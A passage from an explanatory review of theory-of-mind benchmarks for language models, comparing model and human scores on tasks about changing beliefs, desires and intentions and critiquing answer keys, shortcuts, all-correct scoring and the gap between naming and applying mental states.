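| Belief | 83.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 44.5% | 41.7% | 25.8% |
| Emotion | 89.5% | 78.7% | 91.7% | 45.8% | 54.7% | 25.8% |
| Intention | 79.0% | 73.8% | 87.5% | 51.9% | 45.0% | 24.0% |
| Action | 76.7% | 76.3% | 95.1% | 55.6% | 51.3% | 23.0% |

People did slightly worse on questions about change, while GPT-4o's scores fell by 36 to 46 points. The type of mental state mattered much less. On questions about change, the ten models' average scores for the four states were within three points of each other.

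GPT-4o beat people on three of the four states when the question was about one scene, probably because the answer is often in the text. In the introduction to his first scene, for example, John "feels insecure about his educational background compared to Beverly's doctorate degree". Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that such questions mostly require matching words to a state named in the text.

The ten-model average also understates what the models could do. The weakest model, a small version of DeepSeek-V2 (2024), got between 3% and 7% of the one-scene questions right, below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options, possibly because it failed to follow the answer format.

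Questions about change were hard partly because the model had to find the right passage. In versions with seven scenes, GPT-4o correctly answered only 26% of questions about the change between the third and fourth scenes. Its score rose to 47% when Xiao and colleagues removed the last three scenes, which could not affect the answer.

Small models still do badly. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three on 3,000 DynToM questions. Qwen-2.5-7B (2024) scored 35.7%, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) 19.7%, and GPT-oss-20B (2025) 13.0%, about the level of guessing. Qwen did 7.3 points better on questions about change than on one-scene questions, so questions about change are not harder for every model. Giving the models the table of planned mental states raised Qwen's score only to 42.2%, Llama's to 22.0% and GPT-oss's to 14.5%.

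### MMEA and the questions about causes

Wang and Tong (2026), in *Beyond Large Language Models*, reached 96.48% in October 2026 on 1,420 DynToM questions, the full sets for 20 settings. Their system, the Multi-Branch Mental Evolution Architecture (MMEA), processes a story one event at a time:

1. It separates the observable facts from their interpretation and proposes different ways the character might see the event, typically keeping at most three. Each combines a view of the self with a view of the event.
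2. It gives each interpretation a strength, by multiplying its confidence in the two views by how well they fit the event, and rescales the strengths into probabilities.
3. For each interpretation, it works out what the character would think and scores 40 "mental factors".
4. It carries earlier interpretations and earlier mental states forward to the next event. Earlier states can make up at most half of the new result.

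Suppose Beverly praises John. If "she respects my skills" scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648 and "she is only being polite" scores 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18, normalising these scores gives probabilities of 78% and 22%. MMEA keeps both possibilities, so a later scene can still favour the second. Language models carry out these steps, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

On the same questions, Gemini-3.8-Flash (2026) scored 84.35% without any added system, and PICTURE, the best specialised theory-of-mind method in the comparison, scored 80.85%. On the questions about why a state changed, Wang and Tong report that MMEA scored 97.50% and Gemini 43.75%. These percentages fit the overall scores only if there were 320 such questions, 16 for each setting. In that case, MMEA got 312 of them right and Gemini 140, and both got about 96% of the other 1,100 questions right.

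MMEA's entire lead over Gemini therefore comes from the "why" questions. On the other questions, including those about whether and how a mental state changed, a general-purpose model from 2026 does not have the difficulty that GPT-4o had.

The wording of the options may explain much of the remaining difficulty. In one story, Melissa is anxious because she thinks nobody expects her to succeed. After a conversation with Jerry, she begins to believe that some people care about her, and this makes her more optimistic. The test-taker chooses among 16 explanations for the change in her emotion. The answer key accepts "Positive interaction with Jerry affects her emotions" but rejects "Jerry's conversation influences her belief", although in the story she becomes more optimistic because of that belief. The accepted option is the only one that contains the word "emotions", so a system could pick it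 by matching its wording to the question.

John's plan has a similar problem. It attributes the first change in his belief to "Beverly's positive feedback" and the first change in his emotion to "Positive feedback from Beverly". If both phrases appear as options, only one counts as correct.

MMEA may be much better at tracking causes, or better at recognising which of several reasonable explanations belongs to the state in the question. A separate human score on the "why" questions would help settle this, but Xiao and colleagues combine these questions with the others about change.

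### What someone used to believe

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested more directly whether models can recover an earlier mental state. For their benchmark, DToM-Track, language models play two characters in a conversation. Before each remark, the speaker writes a thought, hidden from the other character, that starts with words such as "I believe", "I want" or "I will". The researchers schedule each change of mind in advance, usually between turns 4 and 8. At that turn, they instruct the character to adopt the new belief and signal the change with a word such as "Actually" or "Wait".

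In one conversation, Alex wants a restaurant table for an anniversary dinner and assumes the restaurant takes same-day bookings. Ben, the manager, knows it requires 24 hours' notice, and Alex learns this at turn 4. The AI system must say what Alex believed before and after learning this, and when the belief changed. The earlier belief still matters after Alex gives it up, because it could explain why Alex left the booking so late.

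The benchmark has 5,794 questions with four options each. Nguyen and colleagues tested six models, most of them from 2024:

| Model | Belief before the change | Belief after the change | When it changed | False belief | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 40.9% | 71.3% | 76.1% | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Mistral Large | 40.0% | 65.7% | 75.1% | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6% | 68.5% | 75.0% | 45.9% | 55.1% |
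| Ministral-14B | 30.0% | 64.9% | 77.8% | 42.0% | 51.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 12.1% | 57.9% | 47.2% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 15.6% | 55.0% | 53.6% | 34.0% | 35.7% |
| Average | 27.7% | 63.9% | 67.5% | 44.7% | 49.8% |

Every model scored much lower on questions about earlier beliefs than on questions about current ones. The average for earlier beliefs was 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the two smallest models scored well below 25%, so they were consistently choosing a wrong answer. In Alex's case, the new belief is one of the wrong options in the question about the earlier belief. A system that always gave the latest belief would answer all the questions about current beliefs correctly and none of those about earlier beliefs.

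This weakness barely affects the overall scores. Only 340 questions are about a state before a change, so a model that got all of them wrong could still score 94%.

Nguyen and colleagues compare the result to recency effects in human memory, in which new information makes older information harder to retrieve. They did not give the questions to people, so the size of the human effect on this test is unknown. The signal phrases may also partly explain the high scores for timing, since a model can look for the turn that contains "Actually".

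The benchmark has 1,639 questions on intention, 1,529 on desire, 1,136 on belief, 774 on emotion and 716 on knowledge. But Nguyen and colleagues give accuracy by type of question rather than by mental state, so their results don't show whether a former desire is harder to recover than a former belief.

### Bargaining and persuasion

Desires and beliefs also shift in unscripted conversations. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses 395 conversations from CaSiNo, an earlier dataset in which two people play neighbouring campers and bargain over food, water and firewood. Five graduate students labelled what each person's priorities were after every round, and what each thought the other's were. The intention labels come from CaSiNo's existing annotations of negotiating tactics.

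These are the labels for one camper in one of the conversations:

| Round | What happens | Second camper's desires, in order | First camper's belief about them | Second camper's intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each asks what the other needs | Not known | Not known | Discover preferences |
| 2 | The first needs all three items; the second asks which matters most | Not known | Not known | Discover preferences |
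| 3 | The first prefers food to firewood; the second also needs food, cares little about water, and asks for all the firewood | Food, firewood, water | Food, firewood, water | Describe a need; point out an item they don't need |
| 4 | The first offers two units of food but wants the firewood; the second insists on all the firewood and settles for one unit of food | Firewood, food, water | Firewood, food, water | None |

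The second camper's top priority seems to change from food to firewood. However, CaSiNo gave each participant a fixed order of priorities before the conversation began. What changes is the evidence, and the labels follow what the conversation has revealed so far. The second camper may still have wanted food most and simply made a concession. A system that said so could be right about the person and wrong by the answer key. (The last intention is "None", despite the firm offer, because the label covers negotiating tactics and not commitments.)

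The table gives results with step-by-step reasoning for the two best models, both from 2023. The intention figures are F1 scores, because a remark can have several intentions.

| | Desire | Belief | Intention | All three right in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 58.2% | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 50.1% | 40.5% | 39.9% | 3.7% |
| People | 91.1% | 91.1% | 83.8% | 43.8% |

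The form of the question greatly affected these scores. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 62.8% on desire when Chan and colleagues asked for the high, medium and low priorities together in one prompt, 40.0% when they asked for each separately, and 20.1% when they asked for a single ranking. When asked for each priority separately, GPT-4 sometimes named the first and last of the three items correctly but said it had no information about the middle one.

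For *PersuasiveToM*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) labelled 525 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. In one, Bob wants Alice to join a botanical garden tour, but she would rather go shopping. Bob's desire stays the same throughout, while Alice is labelled as unlikely to join after his first attempt, neutral after his second, and unlikely again after his third.

| | Desire | Belief | Intention |
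|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader's states: GPT-4o (2024) | 98.8% | 89.5% | 46.0% |
| Persuader's states: people | 100% | 92.3% | 78.0% |
| Listener's states: GPT-4o | 50.1% | 80.0% | 88.8% |
| Listener's states: people | 84.6% | 87.9% | 94.5% |

GPT-4o almost always identified the persuader's fixed desire, but it correctly answered only half of the questions about the listener's changing desire. Guessing would get a third of them right. Models made most of these mistakes in the middle of a conversation, when the listener was wavering. They more easily recognised a refusal at the start or an agreement at the end.

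In both benchmarks, the model only observes the conversation, whereas SocialMind-Change asks it to influence what the characters think.

### Getting every answer right

An average score does not show whether a system has followed any one character throughout. All-correct scoring, which ToMBench and CoMMET apply to a single story, gives credit only if every answer in a sequence is right. Suppose a system must identify a character's belief, desire and intention in each of five scenes, and each answer has a 90% chance of being right. If its errors are independent, the probability that all 15 answers are right is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. To get 90% of sequences completely right, it would need 99.3% accuracy on each answer.

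But errors are rarely independent. With the same 90% accuracy, the all-correct score could be 90% if the errors all fell in the same tenth of the sequences, or 0% if every sequence contained at least one error.

In PersuasiveToM, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the listener's desire from 50% to 69%, but the share of conversations in which it got every such question right fell from 19% to 7%. Each conversation has about 4.7 of these questions, so if errors were independent, that share would have been roughly 4% without the reasoning and 17% with it. GPT-4o made fewer errors with the reasoning, but they were spread across nearly every conversation instead of being concentrated in some of them. Reporting only one of the two scores would give a misleading picture of what the reasoning did.

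People often fail to meet this standard too. In PersuasiveToM, they tracked the listener's desires correctly throughout 61% of conversations, beliefs throughout 56% and intentions throughout 82%. In NegotiationToM, they tracked desires correctly throughout 75% of conversations, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Wang and Tong applied the same standard to event sequences they wrote themselves. MMEA predicted every step correctly in 83.3% of the sequences, and Gemini-3.8-Flash in 16.7%.

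A correct final answer can also hide earlier mistakes. Xiao and colleagues grouped each DynToM question about change with the questions it depends on. In 8% to 16% of the groups, GPT-4o answered the question about change correctly after getting at least one of the others wrong.

All-correct scores fall as sequences get longer, so they are comparable only between tests of similar length. They are also very sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would get full marks on only about 74% of 15-answer sequences.

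### Stories and labels written by language models

Language models wrote the stories in DynToM and the conversations in DToM-Track and PersuasiveToM. Using language models makes it easy to produce thousands of sequences with planned changes in mental states, but the finished text may not show those changes, or may support more than one answer to a question.

Xiao and colleagues had four people check DynToM at every stage. The checkers kept 92% of the characters and relationships, 85.4% of the planned sequences and 88.7% of the scenes. They also rated each question for clarity and for whether the story contained the answer, and the researchers regenerated questions that scored below 4 out of 5. These checks should have removed most implausible stories, but they didn't test whether people would reach the same answers without seeing the key. The ten graduate students who answered the questions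 disagreed with the key more than a fifth of the time. Some of that may be due to fatigue, since they had 23,430 questions to get through.

In PersuasiveToM, a language model also wrote many of the labels. Three graduate students labelled 25 conversations, and Yu and colleagues used these to write instructions for DeepSeek-V3 (2024), which labelled the rest. The researchers then measured agreement between annotators on 100 conversations and found a Fleiss's kappa of 0.76 for desire and 0.78 for intention, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but annotators can agree on a doubtful answer.

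One of Yu and colleagues' examples of GPT-4o's mistakes has a doubtful official answer. Bob recommends Bali for its white-water rafting, volcano hikes and hidden waterfalls. The official answer is that he intends to make the trip seem unique or scarce, but GPT-4o answered that he was trying to win the other person over with concessions, promises or benefits. Yu and colleagues suggest that training models to be polite and safe biases them towards this option, but many readers would probably consider it at least as good as the official answer.

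DToM-Track also used language models for checking. One model had to find every planned change in a conversation, with an F1 score above 0.5. It could meet both requirements even if almost two-thirds of the changes it reported were not in the plan. If some of those extra changes are real, a question about what a character believed "before the update" may have more than one answer.

Models might also do better on text generated by a model from their own family, but the evidence is mixed. LLaMA 3.3-70B did best on DToM-Track, whose conversations were generated by the closely related LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, but it was also one of the largest models in the comparison. GPT-4-Turbo, which generated DynToM, scored only 47.6% on it, behind three other models.

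Using human conversations avoids some of these problems but makes the correct answers harder to establish. NegotiationToM's annotators had to infer what each camper wanted, and their agreement, at 0.79, was barely higher than in PersuasiveToM. A planned story comes with a definite intended answer, which researchers could check against independent human answers, as Tong and colleagues did for CogToM.

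## Separating mental-state errors from reading and memory errors

A system that gives the wrong answer about what Karen is looking for in her kitchen may have misunderstood Karen, misread the story, or lost track of which cupboards she has opened. An ordinary score counts all of these as the same mistake. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of error. In a parsing error, the system misreads an event, such as who moved or what they picked up. In a state-tracking error, it reads each event correctly but loses track of where things are or who has seen what. In a reasoning error, it gets all of this right but draws the wrong conclusion about what someone believes or wants.

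### Giving the system a correct record

To tell these errors apart, Yi and colleagues built PDDL-MIND, which takes over the tracking and then asks the question again. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true afterwards. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers write fixed rules for seven actions, such as moving, opening a container and telling someone something. Under these rules, a character who opens a container sees everything in it.
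2. A language model turns the description of the home into a formal list of what is where.
3. The language model turns the story into a list of formal actions, such as "open, Karen, fridge, kitchen".
4. An ordinary program carries out the actions in order and skips any that the rules don't allow. After each action, it lists what the character has seen and heard.
5. The language model answers the original question using this verified record.

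If the errors disappear once a program does the tracking, then tracking was probably the problem. These are the results on MMToM-QA, the benchmark of household searches that includes Karen, compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting:

| Model | Belief, ordinary prompting | Belief, verified record | Goals, ordinary prompting | Goals, verified record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 93.3% | 92.7% | 51.5% | 89.0% |
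| GPT-4o (2024) | 85.3% | 91.0% | 43.5% | 85.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct (2025) | 70.6% | 80.3% | 42.0% | 68.7% |

With ordinary prompting, Claude did no better than guessing on goals, but with the record it got nearly nine in ten right. Its belief score hardly changed. (The averages that Yi and colleagues report imply that they used 350 questions for ordinary prompting and all 600 for the full procedure, but this could not produce a gap of 37 points.)

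They also tested GPT-4o with parts of the procedure missing. With ordinary prompting, it scored about 64% overall if belief and goal questions are weighted equally. It scored 77.4% with only the formal list of actions and 88.3% with the full record. So rewriting the story as a list of actions accounts for roughly half of the improvement, and the verified record accounts for the rest.

Yi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like this one mostly test parsing and state tracking, and that models reason about beliefs and goals better than their scores suggest. They recommend that test writers run the same comparison on their own benchmarks. The questions a model still fails when it has a correct record are better evidence about its reasoning.

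### What the record gives away

Yi and colleagues also examined 40 questions that GPT-4o got wrong despite the procedure, 20 from MMToM-QA and 20 from MuMA-ToM, the benchmark about helping and hindering. In 13 cases, the record was wrong or incomplete. In one of these, the language model classified a kitchen cabinet as a location instead of an object, so the program rejected David's attempt to open it, and GPT-4o had to answer from a record in which he had seen no cabinets. In the other 27 cases, the record was correct but GPT-4o reasoned badly.

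This doesn't contradict their conclusion, because a procedure that removes tracking errors should leave mostly reasoning errors. Yi and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would still get about 8% of questions wrong through bad reasoning, which is two-thirds of its remaining 12% error rate. But their review covers only the errors that remained, so it doesn't show what caused the much larger number that the record removed. To find that out, they would need to review failures under ordinary prompting.

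Some of those may have been reasoning errors too, because the record describes the layout of the home and also lists, after each action, the objects the character has seen. Many goal questions depend on inferring that if Karen saw something and left it, she probably doesn't want it. A system with the list could answer these questions by choosing the option that isn't on it, without considering why she closed the door.

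Claude's belief score also suggests that it was following the story fairly well without help. Only one of the three types of belief question depends on what the character has passed, and a system can pass the other two without tracking anything. If Claude answered 50 questions of each type, its score of 93.3% means that it got at least 40 right on the type that requires tracking. A model that had lost track of the search should have done worse.

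GPT-4o sometimes made the mistake even when it was given the list. In one story, Karen opens and closes the fridge and then the microwave, and the record shows that she has seen a bag of chips. The question is whether she wants the chips or a remote control. GPT-4o wrote that she "might be looking for something else", then chose the chips because nothing she had done seemed related to a remote control. GPT-4 made the same error on almost every question of this type in 2023.

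The conclusion also depends on what counts as theory of mind. Percepts and knowledge are two of the seven kinds of mental state in the ATOMS taxonomy, so by that definition PDDL-MIND does some of the mental-state reasoning itself when its program works out what each character has seen.

Researchers could settle much of this by giving Claude a verified record of where everything is and what Karen does, but leaving out the lists of what she has seen. If Claude still scored near 89% on goals, its earlier failures were probably due to tracking. If its score fell back towards 50%, it had been getting the inference from the lists. Researchers could also add stories in which Karen sees what she wants but leaves it for a good reason, such as having her hands full, so that choosing whatever isn't on the list would give the wrong answer.

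### Altered stories

A right answer can mislead as well. In early 2023, GPT-3.5 could solve Kosinski's story about the popcorn bag with a "chocolate" label, and a similar story in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed one feature of each story at a time so that the usual answer was no longer right:

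| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for the usual answer, now wrong |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read the label | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
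| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. A machine that gets a hundred problems such as 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply, even though it is right more than 99% of the time.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) wrote altered versions of all of Kosinski's stories. GPT-4 (2023) scored 97.5% on the ordinary moved-object stories, but 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the objects were on top of them. An older GPT-3 model had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two versions, respectively. GPT-4 did better on the standard stories and worse on these altered ones, as we would expect if it had learned that characters in such stories look in the old place.

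In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) added one missing step at a time to stories about transparent containers to find where the reasoning fails. GPT-4 scored 20% without any added steps, and explaining that anyone could see inside made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container after reading the label raised the score to 40%, and adding that she looked and "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. Changing this phrase to "recognizes what it says", about the label, lowered the score to 27%, so the improvement did not come from the story's extra length.

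Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises its contents, which they describe as a gap in common sense. But as with the lists of seen objects in PDDL-MIND, the added words state what the character knows, so they may have supplied the inference the test was meant to measure.

### How newer models do

de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, since the originals may have appeared in models' training data. They scored two items for each of seven alterations. Claude, with step-by-step reasoning, got full marks on five of the seven, including the transparent container with a misleading label. GPT-5 (2025) did nearly as well on those five. But in the moved-object stories, neither model got any marks when the object was on top of the containers, and only GPT-5 got partial credit when the containers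 were transparent. In one of these stories, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude's summary of its reasoning called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

de Haan and colleagues suggest that these two changes are obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Another possibility is that the answer key is less secure than it looks, since Adu might glance at the chest before noticing the flower elsewhere. Hu and colleagues point out that people also do worse on altered stories, though not as badly as the models in that comparison. They add that the wording may mislead, because readers expect a story to mention only what matters. A story that describes the label on a transparent bag seems to imply that the label is important.

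True-belief stories expose a similar habit. de Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from an earlier study on a reworded version of ToMi, the benchmark based on the Sally-Anne task. As OpenAI's o3-mini (2025) spent more effort on reasoning, it got better at false beliefs and worse at true ones:

| Reasoning effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
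| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini apparently became more likely to treat the character as mistaken. A test with only false-belief questions would have shown it becoming almost perfect, while the average over true- and false-belief questions would have shown no change. Not every reasoning model does this. With more reasoning effort, OpenAI's o1 improved on true beliefs from 37% to 49% and stayed above 95% on false ones.

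### Control items

Test writers can also design items so that shortcuts fail. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses stories about the colours of objects and randomises the order of the clauses, so a model can't succeed by repeating the last colour mentioned. Each false-belief item also mentions two colours, so copying a colour from the text isn't enough. A small model with three billion parameters scored 94% on a version with only one colour. It scored 28% on the version with two, where guessing would give 50%, so most of its apparent understanding of belief on the easier version was copying.

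Another control is to ask about the facts of the story, as in the original Sally-Anne task. These questions can be hard for language models. In *CogBattery* (2026), models averaged 77% on false-belief stories and 89% on true-belief stories, but only 30% on the accompanying check questions. People scored 98%, 99% and 67%, respectively. If a model names the right location but fails the check, its correct answer is weak evidence that it followed the story. The low human score on the check questions suggests that some of them were hard or unclear. Between 16 and 34 models got all 14 main questions right, depending on how the researchers presented the questions.

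### Human-like answers or human-like computation

Hu and colleagues argue that even if a model passed the ordinary stories, the altered ones and the controls, researchers would still disagree about whether it has theory of mind. This is because some ask whether the model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it reaches them by the same computation. A machine that looks up 7 × 8 in a stored table gives the same answer as one that multiplies, but only the second can handle numbers outside the table. Most claims that language models have theory of mind rest on matching answers. Most claims that they lack it rest on altered stories, which researchers use to argue that the model must work differently from people, and both sets of results can be correct.

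Hu and colleagues want tests to target the computation behind theory of mind, since nobody can write a question for every situation in which people use it. They also warn about "training away", in which a developer adds each published failure to the model's training. The model can then pass those items by memorizing the answers, without any change in how it works. They recommend testing openly available models that stay fixed, stating what each item requires besides theory of mind, and measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect.

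Any test covers only a few situations, so knowing how a model got its answers helps predict what it will do in the others. The answers still matter more than the method to someone choosing an assistant. A model that understood users in an entirely non-human way would be just as useful if its answers were correct in every situation.

But evidence about the method is hard to interpret. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions about nested beliefs. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, improved from 24% to 86% on fourth-order questions, a level of nesting absent from the training data. GPT-4o scored 46%. The written reasoning of the three smallest models shrank to very little during training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it became 88% shorter, while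 accuracy on another set of nested-belief questions rose from 41% to 79%. Models trained only to give the right answer did about as well.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned rules that fit how these benchmarks build their stories. The shorter explanations don't prove this, because a model can track beliefs internally without writing them down. The smallest model's scores are a better clue. It scored 93% on one benchmark's bare, structured stories but 73% when the stories were written as natural prose with extra detail.

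Sahin and colleagues found a group of components in a model's middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components respond to false beliefs, out-of-date photographs, and similar mismatches in tasks that don't use ordinary language. The model therefore solves the classic false-belief task at least partly with a general mechanism rather than one specific to minds.

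The model's method may still partly resemble a person's. Bloom and German argued that people, too, need general abilities for the false-belief task, although the results for older autistic children suggest that people also rely on something specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model does too. Either way, detecting outdated representations would not be enough to determine whether Sally wants the marble or wants to avoid it.

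### Scoring the record of beliefs

PDDL-MIND gives the model a record and scores its answer, whereas *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) scores a record that the model writes itself. Using 895 stories from ToMBench, models first listed the facts of each story, each character's beliefs, and the characters' beliefs about one another's beliefs. In a second stage, the models received a reference list of 22,343 beliefs and labelled each one in seven ways, including whether it is true, how the character acquired it and who else has access to the information.

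Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) wrote the best lists, with an F1 score of 61.6%, and got 80.7% on ToMBench's ordinary questions about the same stories. Gemma 3 27B (2025) came second of nine models on the lists but last on the questions. Bawatneh and colleagues also found models that answered every question about a story correctly while recording that a character knew about an event that happened in their absence. In the second stage, models were weakest at judging who shares a piece of information, with accuracies between 56% and 75%.

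The results are better for comparing models than for measuring how much any one of them understands. Gemini's score of 61.6%, for example, doesn't mean that it missed two-fifths of what the characters believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and on 21 stories that people had also annotated, its lists matched theirs with an F1 score of only 73%. GPT-5 decided whether two differently worded beliefs meant the same thing. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the order of the models barely changed.

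OmniToM also records everything as a fact or a belief. In one story, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office that a colleague occupies, and the reference list includes the belief that she must persuade him to leave. OmniToM gives beliefs about desires and beliefs about intentions the same label, so a model could get a perfect score without distinguishing what Xiao Hong wants from what she has decided to do.

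### A checklist for reading a reported score

1. Which model took the test, when, and with what prompt? Without any added system, GPT-4o's overall score on MMToM-QA has ranged from 44% to 61% across studies.
2. What would a system score if it ignored the mental state in question, or always gave the most common answer?
3. Are there separate scores for belief, desire and intention, and for true and false beliefs? Shapira and colleagues suggest taking the lowest score among such groups as the measure of how hard a test is.
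4. Does the system also answer questions about the facts of the story correctly?
5. Does the answer change when the story changes in a way that matters, and stay the same when it doesn't?
6. What help did the system get? A formal record, solved examples or training on similar stories may supply the inference that the test is meant to measure.
7. How did people do on the same items in the same format?
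8. Who wrote the answer key, and if a language model wrote or applied it, how often did people agree?

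## Testing whether a system acts on the mental states it infers

Nearly all the tests so far ask a system questions about characters. An assistant also has to act on what it infers about a person's beliefs and desires, and answering questions correctly doesn't guarantee that it will.

### One story, four questions

In a story from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first three questions below come from the benchmark. The fourth is an addition that requires the system to make its own decision.

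| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? | No |
| Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? | Pay |
| She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? | Yes |
| You run the shop's help desk and know about the mould. What do you do? | Tell her before she pays |

The awareness question tests explicit theory of mind, or recognising a mental state when asked about it. The behaviour and judgment questions test applied theory of mind, or using that state to predict or evaluate what a person does. These last questions don't mention what Mary knows, so the system has to realise that her knowledge matters.

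SimpleToM has 1,147 of these two-sentence stories. They avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which could reveal what is being tested. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each type of question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
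| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o scored far below chance on judgment, meaning it usually called the action unreasonable, as if Mary had known about the mould. Reasoning step by step did not always help. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned about how dangerous the snake was and predicted that the neighbour would keep away, without considering that the neighbour did not know it was there.

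Reminding the models of their own answers worked better. When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer to the awareness question into the prompt, its behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% and its judgment score from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o's judgment score rose only to 42.2%.

The awareness scores may exaggerate the gap, though. In every SimpleToM story the character is unaware of the problem, so a system that always answers "no" would score 100% on awareness. The tiny Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8%, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%, which suggests that a habit of answering "no" can matter more than understanding. The correct answer to the judgment question is also always "reasonable". Adding a matching story in which a shop worker has told Mary about the mould would reverse all three correct answers and expose these habits.

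### The gap across four benchmarks

In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues looked for the same gap in four existing benchmarks. They measured it as accuracy on explicit questions minus accuracy on applied ones, and sorted the questions as follows:

- **SimpleToM:** awareness questions are explicit, and behaviour and judgment questions are applied.
- **OpenToM:** questions about a character's attitude are explicit, and questions that take several steps of inference are applied.
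- **DynToM**, with its linked scenes: questions about a state in one scene are explicit, and questions about relations and changes between states are applied.
- **Hi-ToM**, which tests nested beliefs, has no separate explicit questions, so it gives no gap.

| Benchmark | Model | Explicit | Applied | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Qwen-2.5-7B (2024) | 83.4% | 62.4% | 21.0 |
| SimpleToM | Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 99.4% | 27.5% | 71.9 |
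| SimpleToM | GPT-oss-20B (2025) | 100% | 36.4% | 63.6 |
| OpenToM | Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.5% | 38.0% | 8.5 |
| OpenToM | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.1% | 40.9% | 5.2 |
| OpenToM | GPT-oss-20B | 35.1% | 35.9% | −0.8 |
| DynToM | Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.5% | 37.8% | −7.3 |
| DynToM | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 13.7 |
| DynToM | GPT-oss-20B | 16.6% | 11.7% | 4.9 |

The gap is large only on SimpleToM, possibly because the other benchmarks don't really separate naming a state from using it. In one OpenToM story, Amir likes scarves and watches Diego move one from a basket to a donation bin. The explicit question is how Amir feels about this, and the applied question is how full the basket now is from Amir's perspective, which is still a question about what he believes. Similarly, answering a DynToM question about how a belief changed requires the model to name two beliefs but not to act on either.

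Saxena and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap. The models might lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to behaviour, or they might be capable of it but not do it unprompted. To find out, they gave the models different kinds of help. One was a reminder of the model's own answer, as in SimpleToM. Another was a solved example from a related story. They also tried briefly training the model on that example and then undoing the training before the next item. These are Llama's results on SimpleToM:

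| Help given | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Reminder | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| Solved example | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Brief training | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder and brief training | 69.7% | 33.7% |

Llama could therefore predict behaviour much better than it did unaided, which supports the second explanation for that task. Its judgments hardly improved, and the solved example made them worse. Saxena and colleagues conclude that much of the gap is recoverable, but that their results don't rule out a real lack of ability.

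A solved example might also help just by showing which kind of answer tends to be right. GPT-oss predicted behaviour equally well (73.4%) whether its example came from a related or an unrelated story, so it probably wasn't learning anything about the particular situation. All three models are small, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

### Choosing what to say

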